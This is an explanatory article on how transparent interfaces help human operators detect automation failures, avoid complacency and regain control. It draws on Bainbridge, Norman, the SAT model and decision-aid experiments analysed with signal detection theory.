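# How transparent interfaces help operators detect automation failures, avoid complacency and recover control

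## Supervising automation and the meaning of transparency

Interface transparency is a design principle for automated systems that need a human supervisor. A transparent interface shows the supervisor what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tested such interfaces with drones, aircraft, cars, robots and nuclear plant simulators. They hope transparency will help supervisors notice failures sooner.

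Consider a supervisor, usually called the operator, who looks after a water tank with an automatic level controller. A sensor measures the water level, the controller compares the reading with a target of, say, two metres, and a motor opens the feed valve a little when the level is low and closes it a little when the level is high. Engineers call this circuit a control loop. Before the plant had a controller, the operator was part of the loop, reading the gauge, turning the valve and seeing the result, but now the operator only watches. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that the operator still has to check that the automation is working correctly and, if it is not, either call someone more experienced or take over, which means steadying the process by hand while working out what went wrong.

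### How automation fails

Some definitions of "automation failure" cover only machines that break. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and that either fault limits what models of human performance can explain. Under the narrow definition, the automation did not fail in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the flight control software did what its designers had specified, even though it acted on false readings from a sensor. If every unwelcome surprise counts as a failure, two experimenters can both report on "automation failure" when they have studied quite different things.

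For a supervisor, the sensible definition is that automation fails when it does not do what the situation requires, whether it is broken, working from wrong data or outside its design limits. Operators already think this way. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that an engineer may not count a sensor as part of the automation, but an operator who loses the function will still call it an automation failure.

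*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) classifies automation failures using a scheme Skraaning developed with Jamieson. Elementary failures arise inside the automation. Systemic failures arise from how sound parts, faulty inputs and design assumptions combine. In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads the operator, hides something from them or blocks them. The table applies these categories to the tank.

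| What goes wrong | At the tank | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Broken component | The controller loses power and the valve stays where it was | Elementary failure |
| Bad sensor input | The sensor sticks at a high reading, so a healthy controller shuts the feed and the tank runs dry | Systemic failure |
| Limit exceeded | A leak drains more water than the fully open valve can supply | Systemic failure |
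| Wrong advice | A diagnostic aid blames the pump when the pipe is blocked | Interaction breakdown |
| Unexpected mode | After a restart the controller holds the valve still instead of holding the level | Interaction breakdown |

A fourth group, not shown in the table, covers human and organisational slips, such as switching the automation off by accident. The boundaries between groups are not sharp. Faulty sensors that feed the automation count as systemic failures, yet in their reply to fifteen commentaries Skraaning and Jamieson classify an airliner's iced-up airspeed instruments as an elementary failure. They classify failures by mechanism rather than by what the operator experiences, so two failures that look identical from the control room can belong to different groups.

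A more pressing question for the operator is whether the failure triggers an alarm. A controller that loses power normally will, but a stuck level sensor is a silent failure. If the operator's screen takes its reading from the same sensor, the screen shows a healthy level while the tank empties.

A slow leak is worse in one respect, because the controller masks it. The level dips slightly, the controller opens the valve from 40% to 45%, and the level returns to two metres. As the leak grows, the valve opens further. The valve position is evidence of the leak, but the level display stays correct and reassuring, so an operator watching it has no particular reason to look at the valve. The level starts to fall only when the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large and little time is left. Bainbridge described this as camouflage, in which the control system cancels out the trends that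 would have warned the operator.

Experiments have covered this range of failures poorly. In one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and matched 93 failure events to the classification. Skraaning and Jamieson report that 88% of the studies used unexpected or hidden modes and only two used a systemic failure. Another commentator, Loft, conceded that most laboratory studies, including Loft's own, expose participants to a fixed number of random failures. Operators in the field can often learn which circumstances cause problems for their automation, while participants facing random failures can learn only how often failures occur. This difference limits how far laboratory results apply to a control room.

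### How supervision fails

Complacency means checking automation less than the situation warrants, so that failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a shift of attention from the automated task to the operator's manual tasks, and notes that this may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. The word's suggestion of laziness is therefore misleading. Some researchers infer complacency only after an operator has missed a failure, which is close to circular. The alternative is to compare how often operators check the automation with how often they should.

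Automation bias is relying on the automation's output instead of looking for information oneself. The tank operator shows it when they accept the aid's assessment of the pump without checking the flow meter.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms *misuse*, for overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, for neglect of it. They attribute disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

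A decision aid recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. Misuse of the aid means accepting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Experimenters therefore need to measure both the correct acceptance rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. A display that only makes operators more likely to accept any advice will raise the acceptance rate and lower the rejection rate. Psychologists call this general tendency response bias and distinguish it from sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

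Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. At the leaking tank, it would mean seeing that the valve is at 80%, understanding that water must be escaping somewhere, and expecting the valve to reach its limit. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out actions. According to a NASA presentation, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits while the automation performs correctly and greater problems when it fails. A related worry, called the automation conundrum, is that the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information or intervene effectively.

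### Bainbridge and Norman

Bainbridge had recognized most of this by 1983. Her paper starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

Bainbridge thought people were unfit to monitor automation. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". Plants install computers because they decide faster than people and take more into account, so no operator, however attentive, can check in real time that the decisions are correct.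 The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place.

Taking over is no easier. Manual skill and knowledge of the plant fade without practice. An operator also needs time to form a picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to act at once has no time for this.

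Two of her recommendations anticipate transparency. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than decline gracefully, which hides the problem. And where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria that the person can understand, at a pace they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. She was much less hopeful about displays. A screen could show the currently correct range for each variable, but operators will not watch it if the control computer hardly ever fails.

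Six years later, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990) that the fault lay in poor feedback rather than in automation itself. One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

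Norman then imagined the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's seat, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer who had to hold more and more correction would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have started looking for the cause. Norman also described a case without automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered callouts anyway. Norman concluded that the problem is a lack of feedback, whether from a machine or a person. He thought designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it.

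Norman's argument implies that a better interface should solve much of the problem, whereas Bainbridge's implies that an interface helps only operators who are looking at it. Norman's own evidence partly supports Bainbridge. In a third case, an autopilot quietly compensated for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel in front of the pilots, but neither noticed until the flight engineer had queried a fuel gauge. When Norman joined an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's movement despite having read the accident report. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that visible information can still fail to help operators. Norman accepted this. He wanted continual feedback of the kind a colleague gives in conversation, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it without producing a nagging back-seat driver.

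His position still has defenders. Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the main task of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but an accident still happens.

### Two meanings of transparency

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish as "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". Seeing-into transparency makes the automation itself visible, while seeing-through transparency makes it unnoticeable. For example, a person steering a remote robot through a good enough link feels in direct touch with the distant scene and forgets the equipment in between. Skraaning, Jamieson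 and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found the conflict between the two meanings troublesome and proposed reviving an older word, "apparency", for the seeing-into sense, but it has not caught on. From here on, "transparency" without a qualifier means the seeing-into sense.

Seeing-through design can be appropriate. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid silently. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little reason to show drivers how it works. They also expect an interface that disclosed everything to overload the operator. Problems arise when designers hide a function they wrongly believe is fail-safe, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX. Skraaning and colleagues leave open whether designers could use a general rule to identify in advance which functions are safe to hide.

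### Three claims for transparency

The NASA presentation raises the question of whether transparency might be a "free lunch" that improves people's response to failures without giving up any of the benefits of automation. That hope depends on three separate claims.

Showing operators the automation's inputs, reasoning and limits is supposed to help them catch more of its failures, and catch them earlier. At the tank, this would mean displaying valve position next to the level, perhaps with a mark for normal. For decision aids, the test is the correct rejection rate, because a display can persuade people to accept good advice without making them better at spotting bad advice.

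The claim about complacency is that transparency keeps operators checking even when the automation rarely fails, because each check takes less effort and gives them more information. Bainbridge's objection is strongest against this claim, because a display cannot hold the attention of someone who has stopped looking at it, and a reassuring display might even give operators a reason to stop looking.

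The third claim is that transparency helps operators recover control. Operators who have followed the automation's state throughout should already have the mental picture that Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to form, so they should be able to resume control sooner and choose a better first action. However, a display cannot restore manual skill that fades while the automation is in control.

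## What a transparent display shows

A display can expose a failure only if it shows something that the failure changes. A mode indicator helps the tank operator notice that the controller has restarted in the wrong mode, but it reads the same whether the level sensor is working or stuck. Interfaces called "transparent" vary considerably in what they show, and therefore in which failures they can reveal.

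### The Recommender display

A series of experiments at the University of Western Australia uses a simulated decision aid called the Recommender. The operator has to send one of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to a search area. A map shows the vehicles, their routes and three numbers for each vehicle, all of which are better when lower: travel time, how easily others could detect it, and fuel use. Another window shows the weight of each number for the current mission. Yellow symbols on the map mark hazards such as thunderstorms. A hazard on a vehicle's route changes one of its numbers by a stated amount, and the operator can ignore hazards elsewhere. The Recommender combines this information and offers the better vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

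Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight, which is enough to settle the choice. Vehicle 1 has a clear route and would take 38 minutes. Vehicle 2 would take 30 minutes in clear weather, but a storm on its route adds 14, for a total of 44, so the operator should send vehicle 1. The Recommender leaves out the storm, so it recommends vehicle 2.

The low-transparency display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) shows only the recommendation and a small table, with taller rows for the numbers that carry more weight. It contains no information about the storm. The operator can find the mistake only by working through the whole comparison from the map, and by then the aid has saved no effort.

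The medium version comes from *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). This version labels each vehicle "Better" or "Poorer" on each number and adds bar graphs of the Recommender's final scores. Vehicle 2's bar for travel time shows 30. An operator who adds the storm's effect to the figure on the map gets 44 and knows that the bar is wrong, but the display does not show why. Here the operator can easily guess that the Recommender left out the storm, because 30 is the figure without it. If several hazards affected one score, a wrong total could come from a missing hazard, a wrong amount for a hazard, or both.

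The high version shows a symbol above each bar for every hazard that went into the score, with the amount it added or subtracted. The map shows a storm on vehicle 2's route but the graph has no storm symbol above vehicle 2's bar, so the operator can spot the omission by matching symbols, without doing arithmetic. A miscalculation takes slightly more work to spot. If the Recommender had counted the storm but added 10 minutes instead of 14, the symbol would appear with the wrong number beside it.

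That second mistake would also be harmless, since 40 minutes is still longer than 38 and the Recommender would correctly choose vehicle 1. The experimenters deliberately included trials like this so that participants could not simply switch to Plan B whenever they saw an error. Even at high transparency, the operator has to work out whether a visible error matters.

The high display also draws a green outline around the bar of whichever vehicle scores better, which may work against the operator. With the storm missing, the outline goes around the wrong bar, so the graph combines evidence against the recommendation with a bright, easily read cue to accept it. This might help explain why, in these experiments, more transparency has improved the acceptance of correct advice more reliably than the rejection of wrong advice. It is only a guess, because the experimenters added the outline and the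 hazard symbols together.

### Matching the display to the failure

The missing symbol is informative only because the map still shows the storm. If the weather service had never reported the storm, both the map and the Recommender would omit it, and their agreement would reassure the operator. The same problem affects almost everything a transparent display can show.

| Display content | Example | Failure it can expose | Failure it can miss |
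|---|---|---|---|
| Current state and mode | "Holding valve" instead of "holding level" | Lost power, unexpected mode | A healthy controller acting on a bad sensor |
| Goal | Target level of two metres | A wrong or outdated target | A sound target pursued badly |
| Inputs used | Hazards counted in a score | An omitted or outdated input | A false input that the operator's own source repeats |
| Reasoning | "+10 minutes" beside the storm | A wrong calculation or weighting | Correct reasoning from false data |
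| Limits | Valve at 95% of its range | A process about to exceed the automation's capacity | A fault well inside the limits |
| Predicted outcome | Expected level in ten minutes | A plan with a bad result, or a process that departs from the forecast | An error that also distorts the forecast |
| Uncertainty | A wide range around the forecast | A case with weak or conflicting evidence | A confident mistake |

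Most of the gaps in the last column occur because the automation produces the display from its own data, so bad data corrupts both the control actions and the display. To catch the stuck level sensor, the tank operator needs a second sensor, or at least a flow reading that does not fit the displayed level. More detail about the controller's logic would not help, because the logic is sound.

Some failures show up only when operators read several items together. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) use a leaking tank as an example in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, their guidelines for safety reviews of nuclear plants. When the controller can no longer hold the tank's level, operators need to find out quickly whether the fault lies in the automation or in the plant. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend showing both, along with the points where they connect.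 A falling level suggests a leak if the valve is fully open, but a fault in the controller or its sensor if the valve is closed.

The display should show the current mode separately because the same input can produce different behaviour in different modes. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a navigation device that, in a city of one-way streets, suggests quite different routes to the same address in driving and walking modes. A user who has forgotten which mode is on will think the route is wrong, and showing the destination again will not clear up the confusion.

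The automation's reasoning is the hardest item to show faithfully. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish models that people can interpret directly from opaque ones, such as deep learning systems, which need a separate explanation after the fact. That explanation can be a simplified version of the model, which may leave out the step that went wrong. The Recommender does not have this problem because it calculates scores by adding and subtracting.

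Operators can learn some of the information in the table from training instead of a screen. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists instruction about the algorithm as a form of transparency, alongside raw data and confidence ratings. Training can cover fixed limits, such as how much water the feed valve can deliver, but operators need a live display to see how close the valve currently is to its limit.

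### The SAT model

Designers' usual guide to this content is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed were based on it. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory for robots and planning software, which they call agents, and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and anticipating, and listed what an interface would have to show about an agent to support each.

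Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. One prototype control station draws a proposed route on the map as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it works under. In a design that Chen and colleagues borrow from Kilgore and Voshell, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the closest vehicle, which lacks the necessary equipment.

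Level 3 covers the agent's predictions of consequences and of the chance of success, along with the uncertainty of both. It also covers limitations, such as the likelihood of error. A map shaded by risk would belong at this level.

Endsley's stages build on one another, but Chen and colleagues did not think an interface always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry might be able to reject a plan with an obviously bad result after seeing only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning. That would not be enough in the Recommender example, where the predicted travel time looks good because it leaves out the storm.

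Chen and colleagues wanted operators to use the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They did not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, because an operator should trust an agent less if the display reveals that it is unreliable. They also acknowledged that each level adds information for the operator to read. They hoped to offset some of this work by having the computer make projections that the operator would otherwise have to make.

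### Lyons's model and the coactive model

SAT covers what the operator should know about the machine. A slightly earlier model by Lyons, in *A Model for Human-Robot Interaction* (2013), also covers what information the machine should have about the operator. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes both halves of Lyons's model.

The robot-to-human half has four parts. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose, including whether it can override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors. The environmental model covers what it senses around it, and the analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. Lyons gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows that the robot uses these sensors will know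 to doubt its conclusions on learning that someone has compromised them. But as with the Recommender's map, the operator has to learn about the problem from another source.

In the robot-of-human half, the robot communicates its understanding of who is responsible for each task and whether the operator is tired or distressed. Displaying responsibilities could reveal when the person and the machine each leave a task to the other, a failure that the original SAT levels do not directly address. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) later added shared responsibilities and two-way communication to SAT.

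The Coactive System Model, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, is based on observability, predictability and directability. Roughly, the operator should be able to see what the automation is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change its course. A display alone cannot provide directability. As Skraaning and colleagues note, a "glass box" can make automation visible without giving the operator any way to control it. For example, an operator who notices that the storm is missing can choose Plan B but cannot tell the Recommender to include it and recalculate. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment based on the coactive model that met the criteria for their review, so its value for catching failures is supported by argument rather than experimental evidence.

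### How consistent the SAT levels are

SAT has had far more testing, but Skraaning and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was too early to accept the model, partly because researchers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within one design. The levels are inconsistent even among interfaces from the laboratory that invented SAT. If two experiments define "Level 2" differently, researchers cannot combine the results to test a claim about it.

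The same kind of information can appear at different SAT levels. The original report lists an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. It puts an agent's limitations at Level 3, whereas *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a later review, puts them at Level 2. In one army experiment with a robotic supply carrier, the Level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. The Recommender studies also differ slightly. In 2023 Gegoff and colleagues treated the explanation of how the Recommender calculated its scores as part of the step from Level 2 to Level 3, while in 2024 Tatasciore and colleagues assigned it to Level 2. Both teams describe their displays as corresponding only "broadly" to the SAT levels.

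Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition. Many experiments compare some transparency with more, so they cannot show whether operators do better with either display than with a conventional screen or without the aid. The 2023 Recommender experiment had neither a low-transparency nor an unaided condition, and Gegoff and colleagues acknowledged that they could not compare aided with unaided performance.

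Defenders of SAT can answer that the levels were never meant to specify a layout. A convoy planner and a robotic supply carrier reason about different things, so their Level 2 displays should differ. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe the levels as independent kinds of information and regard three research programmes with different tasks as evidence that the model is useful. This is a fair defence of SAT as a checklist for designers, but a weaker one of SAT as a theory that predicts performance, because each designer decides what the levels contain. The claim that the levels are independent also needs better evidence. All 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review moved from less transparency to more, and the SAT studies typically did so by adding each level to the previous ones. That design cannot show whether Level 3 would help without Level 2.

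A more practical answer is to keep the task and display nearly constant, as the Recommender studies do. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the group's work and found that high transparency improved accuracy overall, although the paper's new experiments showed no gain. The group has also partly met the demand for a baseline, since the row heights in its low-transparency display only repeat weights that the operator can read elsewhere on the screen. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues) went further by removing the recommendation in some conditions, which separated the effect of the extra information from the effect of the advice. These studies make a reasonable case for this particular display, but they provide much less evidence on whether SAT's three levels are the right way to divide its content.

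### On the map or in a separate panel

Two displays with the same content can take different amounts of work to use. If a text panel reads "storm on route: not included", the operator has to read it, remember it, find the route on the map and look for the storm. The Recommender's graph is also separate from the map, but it uses the same hazard symbols, so the operator can do most of that work by matching symbols. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that icons and graphics explain why their participants decided faster with the fuller display, when some earlier studies with more text had found the opposite.

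Two experiments on planning missions for several vehicles also suggest that a display's layout may affect whether transparency slows operators. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, Mercado and colleagues conveyed the agent's reasoning through text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map, and found that extra transparency did not slow responses. Stowers and colleagues moved most of the information to an area below the map, with text and a sliding scale, and found that responses slowed as transparency increased. The second experiment also compared different levels of transparency from the first, so layout may not fully explain the difference in results.

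When an operator is supervising a live process, reading a separate automation panel also takes time away from watching the plant. In one nuclear simulator experiment, operators with dedicated automation displays became worse at detecting process deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

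Putting everything in one picture can hide the Recommender's omissions. A designer could integrate the Recommender by putting a tick on the map beside each hazard included in its calculation, and the omitted storm would then stand out as the only hazard on the route without a tick. But if the designer drew only the included hazards to tidy the map, the storm would disappear, and the operator would have no evidence that the Recommender had left it out.

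## Detecting wrong recommendations

To reject a wrong recommendation, the operator has to read it, compare its stated inputs and reasoning with the raw data, notice a mismatch, judge whether the mismatch matters, and choose the other option. Noticing that the storm is missing from the Recommender's graph is only one of these steps. An operator who fails at any of them accepts bad advice, and the final decision does not show which step failed.

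Transparency mainly makes the comparison easier. The operator still has to decide to make it, and then work out whether an error changes the answer.

That last judgement can be hard even with two vehicles and three numbers. The right vehicle is the one that scores better on numbers that together carry more than half the weight. Suppose the Recommender fails to account for a hazard that raises one vehicle's fuel use, and fuel use carries only 10% of the weight. If travel time carries 80%, the mistake cannot affect the choice. If travel time and detectability carry 45% each, and each vehicle is better on one of them, fuel use decides the choice and the same mistake can make the recommendation wrong. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, participants had to combine weights this way on 60% of missions.

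### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, puts numbers on an operator's sensitivity and response bias. The calculation needs the correct acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate. Sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c, are then:

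d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is, and that the operator accepts it if the impression is above a cutoff. Impressions of right and wrong advice form two overlapping normal curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between the peaks, so a d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting.

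The table compares three imaginary displays for an aid that is right on 80 of every 100 missions.

| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| d′ | 1.59 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| c | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| Correct decisions per 100 missions | 83.6 | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted per 100 missions | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

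Replacing A with B or with C raises d′ by almost the same amount, but only C helps the operator catch more errors. B produces the most correct decisions overall because most of the advice is right and B improves how operators handle right advice. A researcher who reports only d′ or overall accuracy could therefore conclude that B improves "accuracy of automation use" and miss that it doesn't improve failure detection.

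Operators may apply the same standard for accepting advice with both displays, even though the change in c, to −0.57 with B, makes them seem more credulous with B. The false acceptance rate is the same for both displays, so the cutoff is in the same place relative to the curve for wrong advice. If B makes right advice look more convincing, the curve for right advice moves away from the cutoff, and so does the halfway point between the curves, from which c is measured. Alternatively, B might make wrong advice look worse while operators relax their standard by just enough to keep the false acceptance rate the same. Both explanations fit the same acceptance and rejection rates, so c cannot be used to tell them apart.

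### Medium and high transparency

The figures for A and B are close to what Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023. They recruited 193 students and members of the public and gave each either the medium or the high display. The Recommender was right on 65% of missions for half the participants and on 90% for the rest. Participants practised 20 missions without the Recommender and then completed 120 with it, with up to a minute for each. They knew roughly how reliable it was, and after every mission they learned whether its advice had been right.

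Participants could accept Plan A and call the Recommender's information accurate, accept Plan A and call the information inaccurate, or choose Plan B. The scoring was unusual because a hit required them to accept a correct Plan A and also judge the information correctly, while a correct rejection required only that they choose Plan B when Plan A was wrong.

Participants with the high display had a hit rate of 94%, against 88% with the medium display. They made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0, and rated their workload slightly lower. The hit rate was lower for the less reliable Recommender when participants used the medium display, but reliability made no significant difference with the high display. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that transparency had removed the extra disuse that an unreliable aid causes.

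The strict definition of a hit weakens this conclusion somewhat. Participants who accepted good advice but misjudged the information behind it did not score a hit, although this is not disuse in the ordinary sense. Part of the gain from the high display could therefore come from participants spotting more harmless errors, which is useful but different from reducing disuse.

The high display did not help participants reject wrong recommendations from the 90% reliable Recommender. They rejected 65% with the high display and 67% with the medium display. Participants with the high display seemed to do better when the Recommender was less reliable, rejecting 76% of its wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable aid studied the extra information less closely, but could not tell whether participants had failed to look at it or had looked without understanding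 it.

This last comparison is based on little data. The 90% reliable Recommender made errors on only 12 of the 120 missions, and some errors could be harmless, so each participant had at most 12 wrong recommendations to catch. The test for whether reliability affected rejection differently under the two displays was also not significant. The overall result could conceal a small benefit of the high display when errors were common. Reliability made no detectable difference to rejection with the medium display, so medium-display participants using the 65% reliable version probably rejected fewer wrong recommendations than the 76% that high-display participants rejected. Gegoff and colleagues did not report a test of that comparison.

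The three answer buttons could also have shown why people accepted a wrong Plan A. Those who called the information accurate had missed the error, and a better display of inputs would help them. Those who called it inaccurate had seen the error but wrongly decided it was harmless, so they need help working out consequences. The published correct rejection rate combines the two groups.

### Six experiments together

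In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues published two more experiments with the Recommender, this time comparing the low display with the high one. They also counted every correct acceptance of Plan A as a hit, whether or not the participant could judge the information. The Recommender gave wrong advice on 20% of missions.

In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the high display and 88% with the low display. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′) did not change significantly, but they were more biased towards accepting recommendations with the high display (c = −0.48) than with the low display (c = −0.30). They correctly rejected slightly fewer wrong recommendations with the high display, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The second experiment, with 88 students, again found more correct acceptance and no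 change in rejection. In the last of its three blocks, participants using the high display had a higher d′ than those using the low display. There was no such difference in the first block, so people may need practice before the extra information helps them.

Both experiments also let participants choose their own level of transparency on some missions, and the first varied the consequences of a wrong decision. Neither change helped participants reject wrong recommendations.

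Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled the two experiments with four earlier ones from the same group, giving more weight to the more precise results. Across all six, high transparency raised the correct acceptance rate and d′, made correct decisions faster and shifted c towards agreement. It did not raise the correct rejection rate, and the researchers attribute the gain in d′ to better acceptance. This pattern matches display B in the table. The pooled result also suggests that the acceptance gain in 2023 was not just a product of the strict scoring.

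Showing that transparency doesn't help operators reject wrong advice is harder than showing that it helps them accept correct advice, because a fairly reliable aid is rarely wrong. In a block of 50 missions, a participant saw 40 correct recommendations and only 10 wrong ones. Someone who would catch 66% of errors in the long run could easily catch five or eight out of ten by chance. With so few errors, a participant may also catch all or none of them, and z is infinite for a rate of 1 or 0. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore replaced these rates with slightly less extreme ones, so a participant who caught all ten errors counted as catching 95%.

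Pooling six experiments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A small benefit to rejection could still have gone undetected. A benefit as large as display C's, 13 percentage points, is less likely to have been missed, particularly since the rejection rate fell slightly in one of the new experiments.

### Removing the recommendation

The recommendation itself may discourage people from studying the information behind it, because they already have an answer. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 142 students in three groups. One group had no graphs, and the other two had either the medium or the high version of the same kind of graphs. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was correct 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

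In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants who had both a recommendation and graphs chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, significantly more often than those who had a recommendation but no graphs. Without a recommendation, participants with graphs chose correctly on 86% of missions, which was not significantly different from those without graphs. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, with graphs helping most when participants had to choose for themselves. However, the experiment did not establish that graphs helped more with a recommendation than without one, because the difference between the two effects was not significant.

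The recommendations themselves also helped. Participants chose correctly on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without, and they made correct decisions about a second faster with them. In this task, removing recommendations to force people to think would make decisions slower and less accurate.

After each choice, participants with graphs also judged whether the information had been accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. Gegoff and colleagues interpret this difference as showing that people scrutinised the information more closely without a recommendation. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one mission in a hundred, so the recommendation can hardly have stopped people from looking at the information.

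The 93% figure is more informative about where detection fails. The system made at least one error on roughly a third of missions. Even if every wrong judgement about the information fell on one of those missions, participants still noticed nearly four in five errors. In 2023, by comparison, users of the highly reliable Recommender rejected only about two thirds of its wrong recommendations. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments differed in several ways and consequential errors may be harder to notice than harmless ones. But it fits the idea that some participants saw the mistake, misjudged its effect and accepted the advice anyway.

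### Experiments in which rejection improved

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) shows the clearest improvement. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent offered them a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, in text and a wheel-shaped chart. The third also showed uncertainty by fading parts of the chart and including statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

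Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Participants rejected about 55% of wrong recommendations with the basic display, 67% when they could also see the reasoning and 81% when they could see the uncertainty as well. Their acceptance of correct recommendations rose from about 76% to 87% and then to 89%. Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, was roughly 0.83, 1.57 and 2.10. Between the second and third displays, c moved from about −0.34 to −0.17, which means participants also became less inclined to agree. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload.

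These rates are based on few decisions. The agent was wrong on three of the eight missions with each display, so each participant's rejection rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The rise from 67% to 81% is less than half a mission per person on average.

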